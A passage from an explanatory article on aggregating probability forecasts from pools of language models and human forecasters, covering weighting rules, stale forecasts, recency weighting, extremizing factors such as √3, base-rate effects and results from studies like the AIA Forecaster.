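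Estimating weights adds error, which grows with the number of weights. With N members and T questions, the added error is about (N − 1)/T of the error variance, so estimating weights for 15 models from 160 questions adds about 9%. Choosing members is a cruder form of weighting that needs less data. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, small crowds of forecasters from the top 2% of earlier seasons were more accurate than ordinary crowds about three times as large. This held whether the forecasters traded in a market or stated probabilities.

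Equal weights should apply to models, not to individual runs. Suppose an operator runs model A nine times and model B once. Averaging all ten answers gives model A 90% of the weight. As in the last section's example, assume that a single answer from either model has an error variance of 1, and that errors correlate at 0.9 between runs of A and at 0.6 between the two models. The average of all ten answers then has an error variance of 0.86. Averaging A's runs first and then giving each model half the weight lowers this to 0.778, close to the 0.775 that the best possible weights give.

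### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Three rules for combining forecasts need no past data. The mean averages the probabilities, and the median takes the middle one. The geometric mean of odds averages the forecasts in log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. The table applies all three rules to three pools of five forecasts.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
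|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% | 50% | 60% | 41% |
| 0.1%, 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% | 50% | 60% | 28% |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 95% | 59% | 50% | 64% |

In the first two rows, one member gives a very low probability. If that member misread the question, the median is the safest rule because it ignores how far off that forecast is. The geometric mean of odds changes the most, dropping from 41% to 28% when that forecast goes from 2% to 0.1%. An operator who uses it should limit how extreme any single forecast can be.

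In the last row, the fifth member may be the only one that has found a decisive article. The median then does not reflect the news at all, while the geometric mean of odds moves furthest. Methods that protect against stray answers can therefore increase lag when evidence is private.

*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes the same difference in general terms. Averaging probabilities tends to preserve disagreement, while averaging their logarithms gives a sharper forecast and is sensitive to probabilities near zero. The logarithmic rule is also externally Bayesian, which means that the result is the same whether the agents update on shared news before or after their forecasts are averaged. Suppose two agents are at 20% and 60%, and both then read a report that triples the odds. They move to 43% and 82%, and the forecast from the geometric mean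 of their odds rises from 38% to 65%. Applying the report to the 38% also gives 65%. The plain mean rises from 40% to 62%, but applying the report to the 40% gives 67%.

Economists have not settled whether the mean or the median is generally better. Wang and colleagues cite studies that favour each and one that found no significant difference. All three rules return 43% for the three agents in the bill example, because any average of identical forecasts equals that forecast.

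### Two tests of learned weights

A learned rule uses weights fitted to past outcomes. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* tested two such rules on ForecastBench. The study sorted 70 language-model forecasters into 16 groups, and all members of a group had answered the same 1,000 or more questions. In each group, the researchers set aside the most accurate model and tested whether two weaker ones could match or beat it together, for a total of 1,121 pairs.

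One learned rule takes a weighted sum of the two probabilities, and the other takes a weighted sum of their log-odds. The weights can't be negative but need not add up to 1. The researchers fitted the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

| Rule | Groups where at least one pair matched or beat the strongest model | Share of all pairs that did so | Share of pairs at least as accurate as both members |
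|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights on probabilities | 11 of 16 | 28% | 96% |
| Learned weights on log-odds | 8 of 16 | 7% | 91% |
| Mean | 8 of 16 | 6% | 66% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8 of 16 | 5% | 61% |

The result of 11 out of 16 shows that a good pair existed in most groups, but an operator might not have been able to find it. The researchers picked each group's best pair by its score on the test questions, and groups contained about 70 pairs on average, so some pairs may have won by luck. They also picked the strongest model by its test score, which makes the comparison harder for the pairs. The learned weights on probabilities were also well ahead of the mean in the last two columns, which don't depend on picking a best pair.

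This result fits the arithmetic of the puzzle. Estimating two weights from at least 500 questions increases the error by well under 1% if the questions are independent. Because the weights need not add up to 1, they can also lower every forecast if both models overpredict yes. In a control experiment, correcting the models one by one could not generally explain the gains.

The random split probably makes the learned rules look somewhat better than they are. Some ForecastBench questions have several parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities and whether it will rain in only one, and a random split can put one part in the training half and another in the test half. In practice, an operator has to fit the weights on old questions and use them on new ones.

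Larger pools gained little. At least one pool of three weaker models matched or beat the strongest model in 12 groups, and the number fell back to 11 with pools of four or five. Learned weights helped more often on finance questions than on politics questions. The strongest models had Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.25 on finance, about as bad as a constant 50% forecast, which left plenty of room for improvement. Their scores on politics were 0.08 to 0.11.

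Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, trained his rules on older questions and tested them on newer ones. He asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Ten were commercial cloud models and five were small models run locally, and none could search the web. He trained the learned rules on 160 questions that had resolved before September 2025. The test set had 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, 48 from his original collection of 208 and 46 that he added later.

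| Rule | Brier score on the 94 test questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The geometric mean of odds did worse than the median. Logistic regression, which gives each model a weight and turns the weighted total into a probability, was the best rule. It was closer to the outcome than the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its lead over the mean came from a few questions on which it was much closer. The neural network was closer than the mean on 62.

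Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than everything in the table except logistic regression. The models had little to go on but still gave confident answers, so much of what the learned rules gained may have come from toning down that confidence. Douven also found a simple formula that imitates the neural network using only the difference between the forecasts of Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. It scored 0.243 on the test questions, but it can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%.

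Douven found some evidence that the weighting also benefits from differences between the models. Models whose errors were less related to the other models' errors tended to get larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), while a model's own accuracy was almost unrelated to its weight. Nine of the 15 models had negative weights. The individual weights are not very informative, because estimating 15 weights from 160 questions gives noisy results.

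His check for contamination matters to anyone who fits weights. The average of the five local models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the average of the ten cloud models on all 208 questions, but only 8.9% worse on the 94 test questions. The cloud models' training data ended later, so they had probably seen more of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended and 44% of those that resolved afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place among the 15 models to ninth, and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

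The test questions also differed in other ways, so Douven repeated the comparison with only the 48 from the original set. The gap was then 13.4%, still far below 35.8%. Weights fitted on old questions can favor a model because it remembers the outcomes. His own learned rules had this disadvantage, since all of their training questions were old. An operator should fit weights only on questions that resolved after every member's training data ended.

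### Members that have not updated

An average can also lag, as the section on testing showed, because some members have not updated since the news came out. If they are a share s of the pool, and the rest have used the same evidence correctly, the general formula is

consensus coefficient = s/(1 − s).

With a quarter of the pool out of date, the coefficient is 0.25/0.75 = +0.33, and with half it is +1.

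Stale members add to the lag caused by private evidence. In a very large pool with private evidence and a gain of 0.6, the consensus coefficient is +0.67. If a quarter of the members are stale, the average moves by only 0.45x and the coefficient rises to 1/0.45 − 1 = +1.22.

Stale members can also hide overreaction. Suppose all members see one shared signal that justifies a gain of 0.4, but those who have updated use 0.6. If a third of the pool is stale, the average moves by 0.4 of the signal and the consensus coefficient is zero. Removing the stale members would then make the average overreact, so an operator should recalculate the coefficient after any such change.

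A language model's forecast can be out of date because the model last ran too long ago or because it can't search. The training data of Douven's models ended between March 2023 and August 2025, so on a question about late 2025 some models were more than two years behind others. The simplest remedy is to rerun every agent, with search, when the forecast is needed. Platforms that collect human forecasts can't rerun people, so they give recent forecasts more weight.

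In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), the researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people in a geopolitical tournament to forecast 261 events by trading in a market or by stating probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the stated probabilities. But teams that stated probabilities beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and good forecasters and recalibrated the result. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from favouring recent forecasts. Metaculus' *FAQ* describes its community prediction as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

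Recency weighting concentrates the weight on a few forecasts, which leaves more of their noise in the average. Suppose a pool has 20 members whose forecasts each have independent noise with a variance of 0.5. News arrives that should move the forecast by an amount with a variance of 1, and 15 members have updated on it. The table shows the average squared error of three rules, with and without news.

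| Rule | After news | Without news |
|---|---|---|
| Average all 20 | 0.088 | 0.025 |
| Average the 15 that have updated | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Average the newest 4 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Averaging only the four newest forecasts removes the lag but does worse than the plain average, even after the news. Averaging the forecasts from every forecaster that has seen the news works much better, and loses little accuracy when there is no news.

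Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, found much the same on 650 Metaculus questions, which averaged 893 forecasts each. The plain median had a Brier score of 0.143. The median of the newest 20% of forecasts scored the same, and a median with weights that fell by about a tenth with each older forecast scored 0.151. Both schemes did worse than the plain median on a measure that compares them with it question by question. Weights that fall this fast leave an average with about as much information as 19 forecasts, even when it includes hundreds.

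Their own method detects when the spread of forecasts changes, as it does after important news. It weights each forecast by the estimated probability that it came after the latest change, then takes the weighted median. This scored 0.137 and beat the plain median on every measure. On a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, it detected a shift in early August 2017. Forecasts made after that shift got weights between 0.8 and 1, and earlier ones got less than 0.25.

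Hassoun and colleagues had to infer from the forecasts that news had arrived, because they didn't know what the forecasters had read. An operator who saves each agent's documents can check which agents have seen a piece of news, drop or rerun the agents that haven't, and weight the remaining forecasts equally.

### Adding a market or a crowd

Many questions already have a market price or a crowd forecast, so the operator has to decide how far the models should move it. The right weight on the model is the slope from a regression like the ones used to detect the lag, with the market's error (outcome minus price) regressed on the gap (model's forecast minus price). Suppose the typical gap is 20 percentage points and outcomes differ from the price by an average of 4 points in the model's direction. The slope is 0.2, so if the market is at 70% and the model at 55%, the combined forecast is 67%.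 The expected Brier score improves by the slope squared times the typical gap squared, or 0.2² × 0.2² = 0.0016.

Even a much less accurate model can therefore improve the market's forecast. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji tested this in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), using 4,974 resolved questions that each had an outside forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. Four open language models made their own forecasts without searching or seeing the outside one. The best of them had a Brier score of 0.095, about 25% worse than the recalibrated outside forecast's 0.076. Combining the models with the outside forecasts lowered the score to 0.073, an improvement of 3.35% (confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

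Their method limits the error that comes from estimating weights. It fits one set of weights for each source, such as Polymarket, and another for all sources together, using only questions that had already resolved. It mixes the two sets equally for a source with 50 resolved questions and relies more on the common set for a source with fewer. Until 150 questions have resolved, the method returns the outside forecast. None of four more flexible alternatives was better by a statistically significant margin.

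The models' total weight was 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. In the example above, a weight of 0.03 would move the market's 70% by less than half a point. On Polymarket, the gain was small enough that it could have been chance. A likely reason is that large markets already reflect most of the information a language model without search can add, although participation isn't a direct measure of accuracy.

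When Tiwari and colleagues also showed the models the outside forecast before they answered, the improvement that combining could bring fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072. An operator who wants to use both sources should therefore collect the models' forecasts first and add the outside forecast only when combining.

The models made their forecasts after the events. The questions came at least 31 days after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs, but Tiwari and colleagues can't rule out that information about the outcomes leaked to the models. On 1,173 later questions that they had set aside for a final check, the improvement was 0.0023, with a confidence interval from −0.0004 to +0.0049. That is about the same size as the earlier improvement, but too uncertain to confirm it.

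Combining market prices with people's stated forecasts can also improve accuracy. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that the combination was significantly more accurate than prices alone. The people evidently had information that the prices did not fully reflect.

### A language model that does the combining

Some operators give a language model all the forecasts and ask it for a single number. Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, tried this on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They gave the model Qwen each expert's forecasts for the last three quarters and the actual figures. They instructed it to give accurate experts more weight, look for lags in the forecasts and correct them, and account for recent trends.

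For forecasts one year ahead, Qwen's percentage errors were about 11% smaller than those of the simple average. The gain was about 23% for GDP growth and 6% for unemployment, with no significant gain for inflation. Two years ahead, Qwen had no significant advantage. With DeepSeek in place of Qwen, the one-year gain was about 8% and only weakly significant.

Ren and Wang then removed the three instructions one at a time. Without the instruction on lags, Qwen's gain fell to 3% and was no longer significant, but removing either of the other two also cut the gain to between 3% and 4%. So the test doesn't show that Qwen recognised the experts' lag in particular. Ren and Wang also measured how many experts had repeated their previous forecast. If Qwen had corrected for repeated forecasts, it should have gained most in quarters with many of them. In those quarters, its advantage was no larger at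 one year ahead, and at two years it was larger but just short of significance.

Data from three quarters are also far too few to estimate a separate weight for each expert, because of the same arithmetic that explains the puzzle. Qwen may have gained mainly from the recent actual figures, which a simple average of forecasts doesn't use. It could also have reproduced some outcomes from its training data, because the survey goes back to 1999 and the prompt named the quarter to forecast. A fair test would use only surveys whose outcomes came after the training data ended, and would compare Qwen with a simple average corrected by a formula for its past lag.

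## How to correct an average that lags

The combined evidence of the three agents who had separate evidence about the bill supports 87%, but none of the averaging rules in the last section gives more than 43%. Closing that gap requires a correction after averaging. The regression that detects a lag also gives the size of the correction, because the consensus coefficient measures how far outcomes tend to lie beyond the average's latest move.

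### Adding part of the latest revision

If the average's errors follow its revisions with a slope of b, the best guess of its next error is b times its latest revision. The operator can add that amount in advance:

corrected forecast = average + b × (average − earlier average).

Suppose a pool's average inflation forecast rises from 2.0% to 2.6%, and the consensus coefficient is 0.67. The correction is 0.67 times the revision of 0.6 percentage points, or about 0.4 points, so the corrected forecast is 3.0%. If the regression also has a constant term, the operator adds that too, which removes any steady bias.

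In the one-update model, a pool of ten forecasters whose noise is all private has a coefficient of 0.45. The correction reduces the pool's average squared error from 0.21 to 0.13, which is the error of a forecaster who sees all ten signals. If a quarter of the noise is common to all members, the coefficient is only 0.12, and the correction reduces the error only from 0.34 to 0.33. Using 0.45 in that case would raise the error to 0.39, so the coefficient has to be estimated from the pool's own record.

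This correction is older than the recent work on overreaction. Kim, Lim and Shaw argued in 2001 that the mean of company analysts' forecasts gives too much weight to what all the analysts already knew, and Crowe made the same argument about economic forecasts in 2010. In the one-update model, a member with the correct gain puts a weight of 0.6 on the common starting point and 0.4 on its own signal. The average of ten such members also puts 0.6 on the starting point, but someone with all ten signals would put only 0.13 on it. Adding a multiple of the revision moves weight from the starting point to the new evidence.

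When the target moves, the correction removes only part of the lag, because the latest revision contains little of the older news that forecasters are still absorbing. In the earlier example of a shock that fades by a tenth each period, the average was too low by 0.40, 0.22 and 0.12 in the first three periods. Adding 0.73 times the latest revision makes the average 0.04 too high in the first period and roughly halves the other two gaps.

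The result also depends on the years the regression covers. For professional inflation forecasts, Broer and Kohlhas found a coefficient of 1.12 over fifty years but 0.57 since 1992. If the average rises from 2.0% to 2.6%, the first coefficient would give a corrected forecast of 3.3% and the second would give 2.9%.

### From revisions to probabilities

Adding part of a revision to a probability can push it past its limits. If the average goes from 60% to 90%, a coefficient of 0.67 gives 110%. The log-odds scale has no limits, and independent pieces of evidence add up on it, so the operator should correct probabilities there:

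corrected log-odds = starting log-odds + d × (average log-odds − starting log-odds).

The starting point is the prior, or the pool's earlier forecast. The factor d corresponds to 1 + b. When d = 1, the average doesn't change. A larger d extremizes the average, moving it further from the starting point, and a smaller d shrinks it back toward that point.

Suppose four agents start from 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that takes it to 60%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 1.5. The average is 60%, but all four pieces together multiply the odds by 1.5⁴ = 5.06, which supports 84%. The correct d, the factor that multiplies the average's log odds, is therefore 4, the number of agents. A common choice is √3, or about 1.73, which gives only 67%.

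### Why sound forecasts have a timid average

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it rates at 70% happen 70% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that an average of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) summarise this result in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* as showing that the average is underconfident, meaning too close to 50%.

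Suppose two agents with independent evidence forecast events that happen half the time. Each forecast is either 70% or 30%, and each agent is calibrated. When they disagree, the average is 50%, which is right. When both forecast 70%, the average is 70%, but the event happens 84% of the time, because the combined odds are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1.

This result holds generally for calibrated forecasts. If a forecast is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome equals its variance, so the average forecast's covariance with the outcome equals the mean of the members' variances. Unless the members always agree, the average's own variance is smaller than that mean, so a regression of outcomes on the average has a slope above 1, which is the same as a positive consensus coefficient. In the example, each agent's forecast has a variance of 0.04 and the average has a variance of 0.023, so the slope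 is 1.72.

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the average through the cumulative curve of a beta distribution. The curve runs from 0 to 1 and has two parameters. When both are 1, the average doesn't change. When both are 3, 70% becomes 84%, 30% becomes 16% and 50% stays the same. Unequal parameters let the curve push averages away from a point other than 50%. According to Wang and colleagues, the method works for both calibrated and uncalibrated forecasts, and an operator can estimate the two parameters together with the members' weights. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the method from yes-or-no events to whole probability distributions and notes that it can also recalibrate a single forecaster.

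Baron and co-authors gave two reasons for extremizing in 2014, which *Two Heads Are Better Than One* describes as compression of the probability scale and partly independent information. Compression arises because a probability near 100% has more room to be wrong below than above. Suppose the right forecast is 95%, and two forecasters miss it by equal amounts in opposite directions on the log-odds scale, at 81% and 99%. Their mean is 90%, but averaging their log-odds gives 95%. Compression occurs even if both forecasters have the same evidence, so it also affects repeated runs of one model. Correcting for independent information requires extremizing, because any average of four forecasts of 60% is still 60%, even if their combined evidence supports 84%.

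### How the factor depends on shared evidence

Satopää and colleagues use a coin example to show that you can't find the right correction factor from the forecasts alone. Someone draws a coin from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin, then flips it. Two forecasters each see heads and put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. The combined forecast should stay at 2/3 if they saw the same flip but rise to 4/5 if they saw different flips of the same coin, even though their individual forecasts are identical in both cases.

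Their model treats all the evidence about an event as a line covered with small positive and negative pieces, and the event happens if the pieces add up to more than zero. Each of N forecasters sees a share δ (delta) of the line, and any two have a fraction of what they see in common, the overlap. On the probit scale, which is similar to log-odds but uses the normal distribution, the correct factor is

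g√(1 − δ)/√(1 − gδ), with g = N/(1 + (N − 1) × overlap).

The formula for g has the same form as the one for the effective number of independent forecasters. The table applies the model to five forecasters who each see a tenth of the evidence and all say 60%.

| Overlap between two forecasters | Factor | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7 | 96% |
| 25% | 2.7 | 76% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 67% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 63% |
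| 100% | 1.0 | 60% |

This fits results from the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament team that identified the first superforecasters. Extremizing generally improved its averages, but teams of superforecasters needed little or none. Satopää and colleagues attribute this to superforecasters knowing a lot and working in groups. In the formula, however, forecasters who know more need more extremizing if the overlap stays the same. With an overlap of 75%, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the factor from 1.3 to 1.4. So the shared evidence must be keeping the factor low.

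They also estimated δ and the overlap from the forecasts on one question at a time, without using past outcomes. Forecasts far from 50% suggest well-informed forecasters, and forecasts close to one another suggest a large overlap. On 123 questions answered by 44 superforecasters, the method's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.123, against 0.132 for the mean and 0.128 for the log-odds average. With repeated runs of one language model, the method would underestimate the overlap and extremize too much, because sampling noise spreads the answers without adding evidence.

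### Where the factor of √3 comes from

Many operators don't know how much evidence their forecasters share. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a factor that is safe without that knowledge. In their setting, an opponent spreads the evidence among k experts to make the combined forecast as bad as possible. The only restriction is, roughly, that each additional expert's evidence is worth less when more is already known. They score a rule by the share of the possible improvement it achieves, where the prior scores 0 and a forecaster with everyone's evidence scores 1.

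For five experts, picking one at random guarantees a score of 0.20, and averaging guarantees 0.34. Extremizing the average away from the prior raises the guarantee to 0.41. The factor that achieves this is

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2)/(k² − k − 1),

which is 1.29 for two experts, 1.48 for four and 1.62 for ten, and approaches √3 as the number grows. For the four agents at 60%, the theorem therefore recommends 1.48, which gives 65%.

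The factor levels off because the same number has to work for very different pools of experts. The right factor is k, the number of experts, if their evidence is independent and adds up, but it is 1 if they all have the same evidence. A factor of 100 would be ideal for 100 independent experts but very bad for 100 copies of one expert. Choosing a factor that is safe for all these pools weakens the guarantee, which for 100 experts is only about 2.6% of the possible improvement.

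The proof covers estimates of numerical quantities under squared error, so applying √3 to log-odds is an extrapolation. It also assumes that every expert uses its own evidence correctly. In the one-update model, a very large pool of members who do so needs a factor of 2.5, but members with θ = 0.5 need only 1.67, because their overreaction already makes the average more extreme. An operator who can measure how much the members share, as described in the section on sharing, has no reason to prepare for the worst case.

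### The base-rate trap

Both examples with 60% started from a prior of 50%, but many questions start much lower. For those, the usual way of extremizing can move a forecast in the wrong direction, because multiplying the average log-odds by d pushes the forecast away from 50%.

Suppose a kind of event happens 10% of the time, and four agents with independent evidence each say 15%. Each agent has found evidence that multiplies the event's odds by 1.59. Together, the four pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 1.59⁴ = 6.4, which raises the forecast from 10% to 41%. But because 15% is below 50%, extremizing away from 50% by a factor of √3 lowers it to 5%. Extremizing away from 10% by the same factor raises it to 20%, which is still too low but moves in the right direction.

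For this reason, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, define extremizing as moving a forecast further from the base rate. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme by this definition than a 30% one, even though 40% is closer to 50%. The published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, keeps this definition.

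The operator therefore needs a starting point for every question. It can be the historical rate for similar questions, the answer of a model that has seen no evidence, or the pool's own forecast before the news. The revision-based correction always starts from the pool's earlier forecast, so it avoids that problem.

### What extremizing did for the AIA Forecaster

The best-documented case of extremizing in an AI pool is the system described in *AIA Forecaster*, which the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Labs published in November 2025. Ten agents, all running on OpenAI's o3 model, search the news independently and write their own forecasts. A supervisor agent then runs further searches to settle their disagreements. If it is highly confident in its new forecast, that forecast replaces the mean of the ten. Otherwise, the system keeps the mean. Finally, the system applies Platt scaling, which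 multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a constant and may add another. The researchers fixed the multiplier at √3 and added nothing, which pushes forecasts away from 50%.

The table gives Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| A model picks the best of ten runs | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten runs and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
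| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor agent with search | 0.1125 |
| Average log-odds of ten runs, multiplied by √3 | 0.1085 |
| Mean of ten runs with Platt scaling by √3 | 0.1076 |

Averaging ten runs improved the score by 0.0042, and scaling the mean improved it by another 0.0064. The supervisor improved on the mean by only 0.0015. The two rules that let a model combine the forecasts without searching did worse than a plain average, apparently because the models gave too much weight to outliers.

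The full system, with both the supervisor and the scaling, also scored 0.1076, so the supervisor seems to have added little once the forecasts were scaled. On the 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the system scored slightly better without the supervisor (0.1242 against 0.1258). Human superforecasters scored 0.1110 on the 498 ForecastBench questions, which is not significantly different from the system's 0.1076.

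Scaling can also improve human forecasts. The best multiplier for the superforecasters' median was 1.72, and even with it they scored worse than the AI system with its fixed multiplier of √3. The best multiplier for the AI system was 2.27, but the researchers kept √3 to avoid fitting the multiplier to the comparison questions.

### Lag or hedging

*AIA Forecaster* attributes the gain to hedging by each model. The researchers suspect that the hedging comes from the training stage in which people rate a model's answers, and they found that changing the prompt did little to stop it. In one example, a model was asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50 metres freestyle a month later. It calculated that the chance of the record falling in any given week was about 0.13%, so the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving. It then lowered its forecast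 from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. In another example, the model lowered its estimate that a bond index would rise within a month from 62% to 60%. The index rose, but that doesn't show 60% was too low, because the index had risen in about 61% of past months.

The ten agents searched separately, however, so a lag from private evidence could also explain the gain. Extremizing the average helps in both cases, but finding the best extremizing factor for single runs can distinguish them. A single run can't lag because of averaging, so if it also needs a factor well above 1, the model is hedging or underreacting.

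The next table shows the best factors in the one-update model, where each is 1 plus the error-on-revision slope. Hedging agents move two thirds as far as they should. The noisy ones also have sampling noise with a variance of 0.05.

| Pool | Best factor for one run | Best factor for the mean of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Correct agents, private evidence | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Hedging agents, shared evidence | 1.5 | 1.5 |
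| Noisy hedging agents, shared evidence | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Hedging agents, private evidence | 1.5 | 3.3 |

In the third row, the factor rises with the size of the pool even though no run has private evidence. It rises because averaging removes the sampling noise that made each run look less cautious. The two-draw method from the section on testing removes this distortion and gives a factor of 1.5 for a single run.

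The report on the AIA Forecaster does not give the best factor for single runs, so its data don't settle how much of the gain from extremizing comes from correcting hedging and how much from correcting lag. Hedging probably explains much of it, because runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves little lag to correct. The supervisor's small gain also suggests this, since it read the reasoning of all ten agents and should have improved the forecast more if each had found something different. But superforecasters, who never went through a model's training, also needed a factor of 1.72, so a need for extremizing doesn't by itself show that a model is hedging.

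The operator should push hedged forecasts away from 50%, but a lagging average away from the prior. For a pool at 15% on an event with a 10% base rate, an extremizing factor of √3 gives 5% if the operator treats the forecast as hedged and 20% if they treat it as lagging. If both problems are present, it makes sense to correct each model's hedging first, then average the forecasts, and then extremize the average away from the prior.

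### When to shrink the average instead

Extremizing makes the average worse when the members all overreact to the same evidence. Suppose four agents start at 50%, read the same article and all move to 80%, which is 50% too far in log-odds. The right forecast is 72%. Extremizing the average by a factor of √3 gives 92%, which has an expected Brier score 0.040 worse than a forecast of 72%. Leaving the average at 80% is 0.007 worse.

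An operator can recognise this case when the individual coefficient in the two-draw regression and the consensus coefficient are both negative. The formulas still apply unchanged. With b = −0.33, the inflation forecast that rose from 2.0% to 2.6% becomes 2.4%. Forecasters without search may need this correction even more, as did Douven's 15 models, whose confident answers were less accurate than a constant 50%.

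By Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem, if every member is calibrated, the slope of outcomes on the average can't be below 1, so the average doesn't need shrinking as a general rule, though it can on a particular question. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this shrinking antiextremizing and point out that it is more likely to be needed when the experts share information that the person combining their forecasts doesn't have. This is common with models, because they often pick up the same features from the same training data.

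Their formula for normally distributed evidence shows that extremizing can move an average the wrong way even when all the evidence is private. Suppose the base rate is 19%, and two experts with equally good evidence forecast 36% and 3%. The mean of the two forecasts is about 20%, just above the base rate, so extremizing would raise it a little. But on the probit scale, 3% is much further from the base rate than 36% is, and the correct combined forecast is 12%. Averaging the log-odds also gives 12%, so it removes most of the problem.

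### Fitting and checking the factor

To estimate the factor d for yes-or-no questions, the operator subtracts the starting log-odds from the average log-odds for each of a set of past questions. The operator then fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on these differences, with the starting log-odds as an offset, and uses the slope as d.

If the true coefficient is b, the correction reduces the average squared error by b² times the variance of the revisions. Error in the estimate of b adds back the squared standard error times the same variance. The correction therefore helps, on average, only if b is larger than the standard error of its estimate. With 400 questions, typical revisions of 10 percentage points and typical errors of 0.4, the standard error is 0.2. The correction then improves the Brier score by 0.0005 on average if b is 0.3, and worsens it by 0.0003 if b is 0.1.

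Shrinking the estimate toward zero reduces the risk. A simple rule is to multiply the estimate b by b²/(b² + standard error²), which turns an estimate of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.2 into 0.21.

The AIA Forecaster paper also tests a correction learned from data, which shows how well a fitted factor carries over to other questions. The uncorrected mean scored 0.1140.

| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
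|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The middle column comes from leaving out one question at a time, fitting the correction on the rest and scoring it on the question left out. Platt scaling fitted this way barely beat the fixed √3. Fitted on questions from a different benchmark, it kept only a little over half of its gain. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls, lost most of its gain. A correction with one or two parameters is safer, fitted on the kind of question the pool will forecast.

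Leaving out one question at a time is too lenient a test if many questions depend on the same event or statistical series, because the other questions then reveal part of the answer. As with weights, the operator should fit the factor on older questions and score it on newer ones, all resolved after every member's training data ended. The operator should also check that the corrected forecasts are calibrated, so that events forecast at about 80% happen about 80% of the time. Very high and very low forecasts should be capped, since a factor of √3 turns 95% into 99.4%.

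The factor is specific to one pool, at one size and one forecast horizon. If the operator adds a model, changes the searches or drops members that have not updated, the old factor no longer applies.

It is also easy to correct the same forecast twice. The weights in the learned log-odds rule from *Two Heads Are Better Than One* need not add up to 1, so their sum acts as an extremizing factor. If two models have weights of 0.9 and 0.8, the rule already multiplies the weighted average of their log-odds by 1.7, and extremizing the result would be a second correction. The rule also has no base rate, so it extremizes away from 50% and can cause the problem described above.

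### Asking agents to predict one another

All the methods so far need a record of past outcomes or a guess about the factor. Another approach is to ask each member to predict the others' forecasts. A member can only base that prediction on what it thinks the others also know, so its answer shows how much of its own forecast rests on shared evidence. Palley and Soll used this idea to correct the averages of human crowds. Each person gives an estimate and predicts the average of the others' estimates, and the method moves the crowd's average away from the average prediction.

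*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) shows that one extra question can be enough to correct the average. In its example, the quantity being forecast is the sum of several independent pieces of news. Each agent sees one private piece and one piece that everybody sees, and expects the pieces it can't see to be zero.

Suppose three agents forecast that a company's sales will differ from expectations by +3, +4 and +5. The shared news might be worth +2 and their private news +1, +2 and +3, for a true difference of 2 + 1 + 2 + 3 = +8. Or the shared news might be worth +4 and their private news −1, 0 and +1, for a true difference of +4. The average is +4 in both cases, so extremizing it by √3 gives +6.9 either way.

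If the operator asks the first agent to predict the second agent's forecast, the cases separate. The first agent expects the second agent's private news to be zero, so it answers with the shared news alone, which is +2 in the first case and +4 in the second. With Q for this answer and n for the number of agents, the correct forecast is

sum of the n forecasts − (n − 1) × Q,

which gives 12 − 2 × 2 = 8 or 12 − 2 × 4 = 4.

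The general case is harder, because some news may reach only two or three of the agents. Frongillo and colleagues prove that one question per agent is enough to recover everything if the questions can be complicated, such as what one agent expects another to expect of a third. With fewer questions than agents, the worst-case loss falls linearly as questions are added, so with ten agents and five questions, half of the possible improvement can still be lost. If each question can involve only a limited number of agents, the loss becomes small once that number is well above the square root of the pool size. In a pool of 100, that means chains of well over ten agents.

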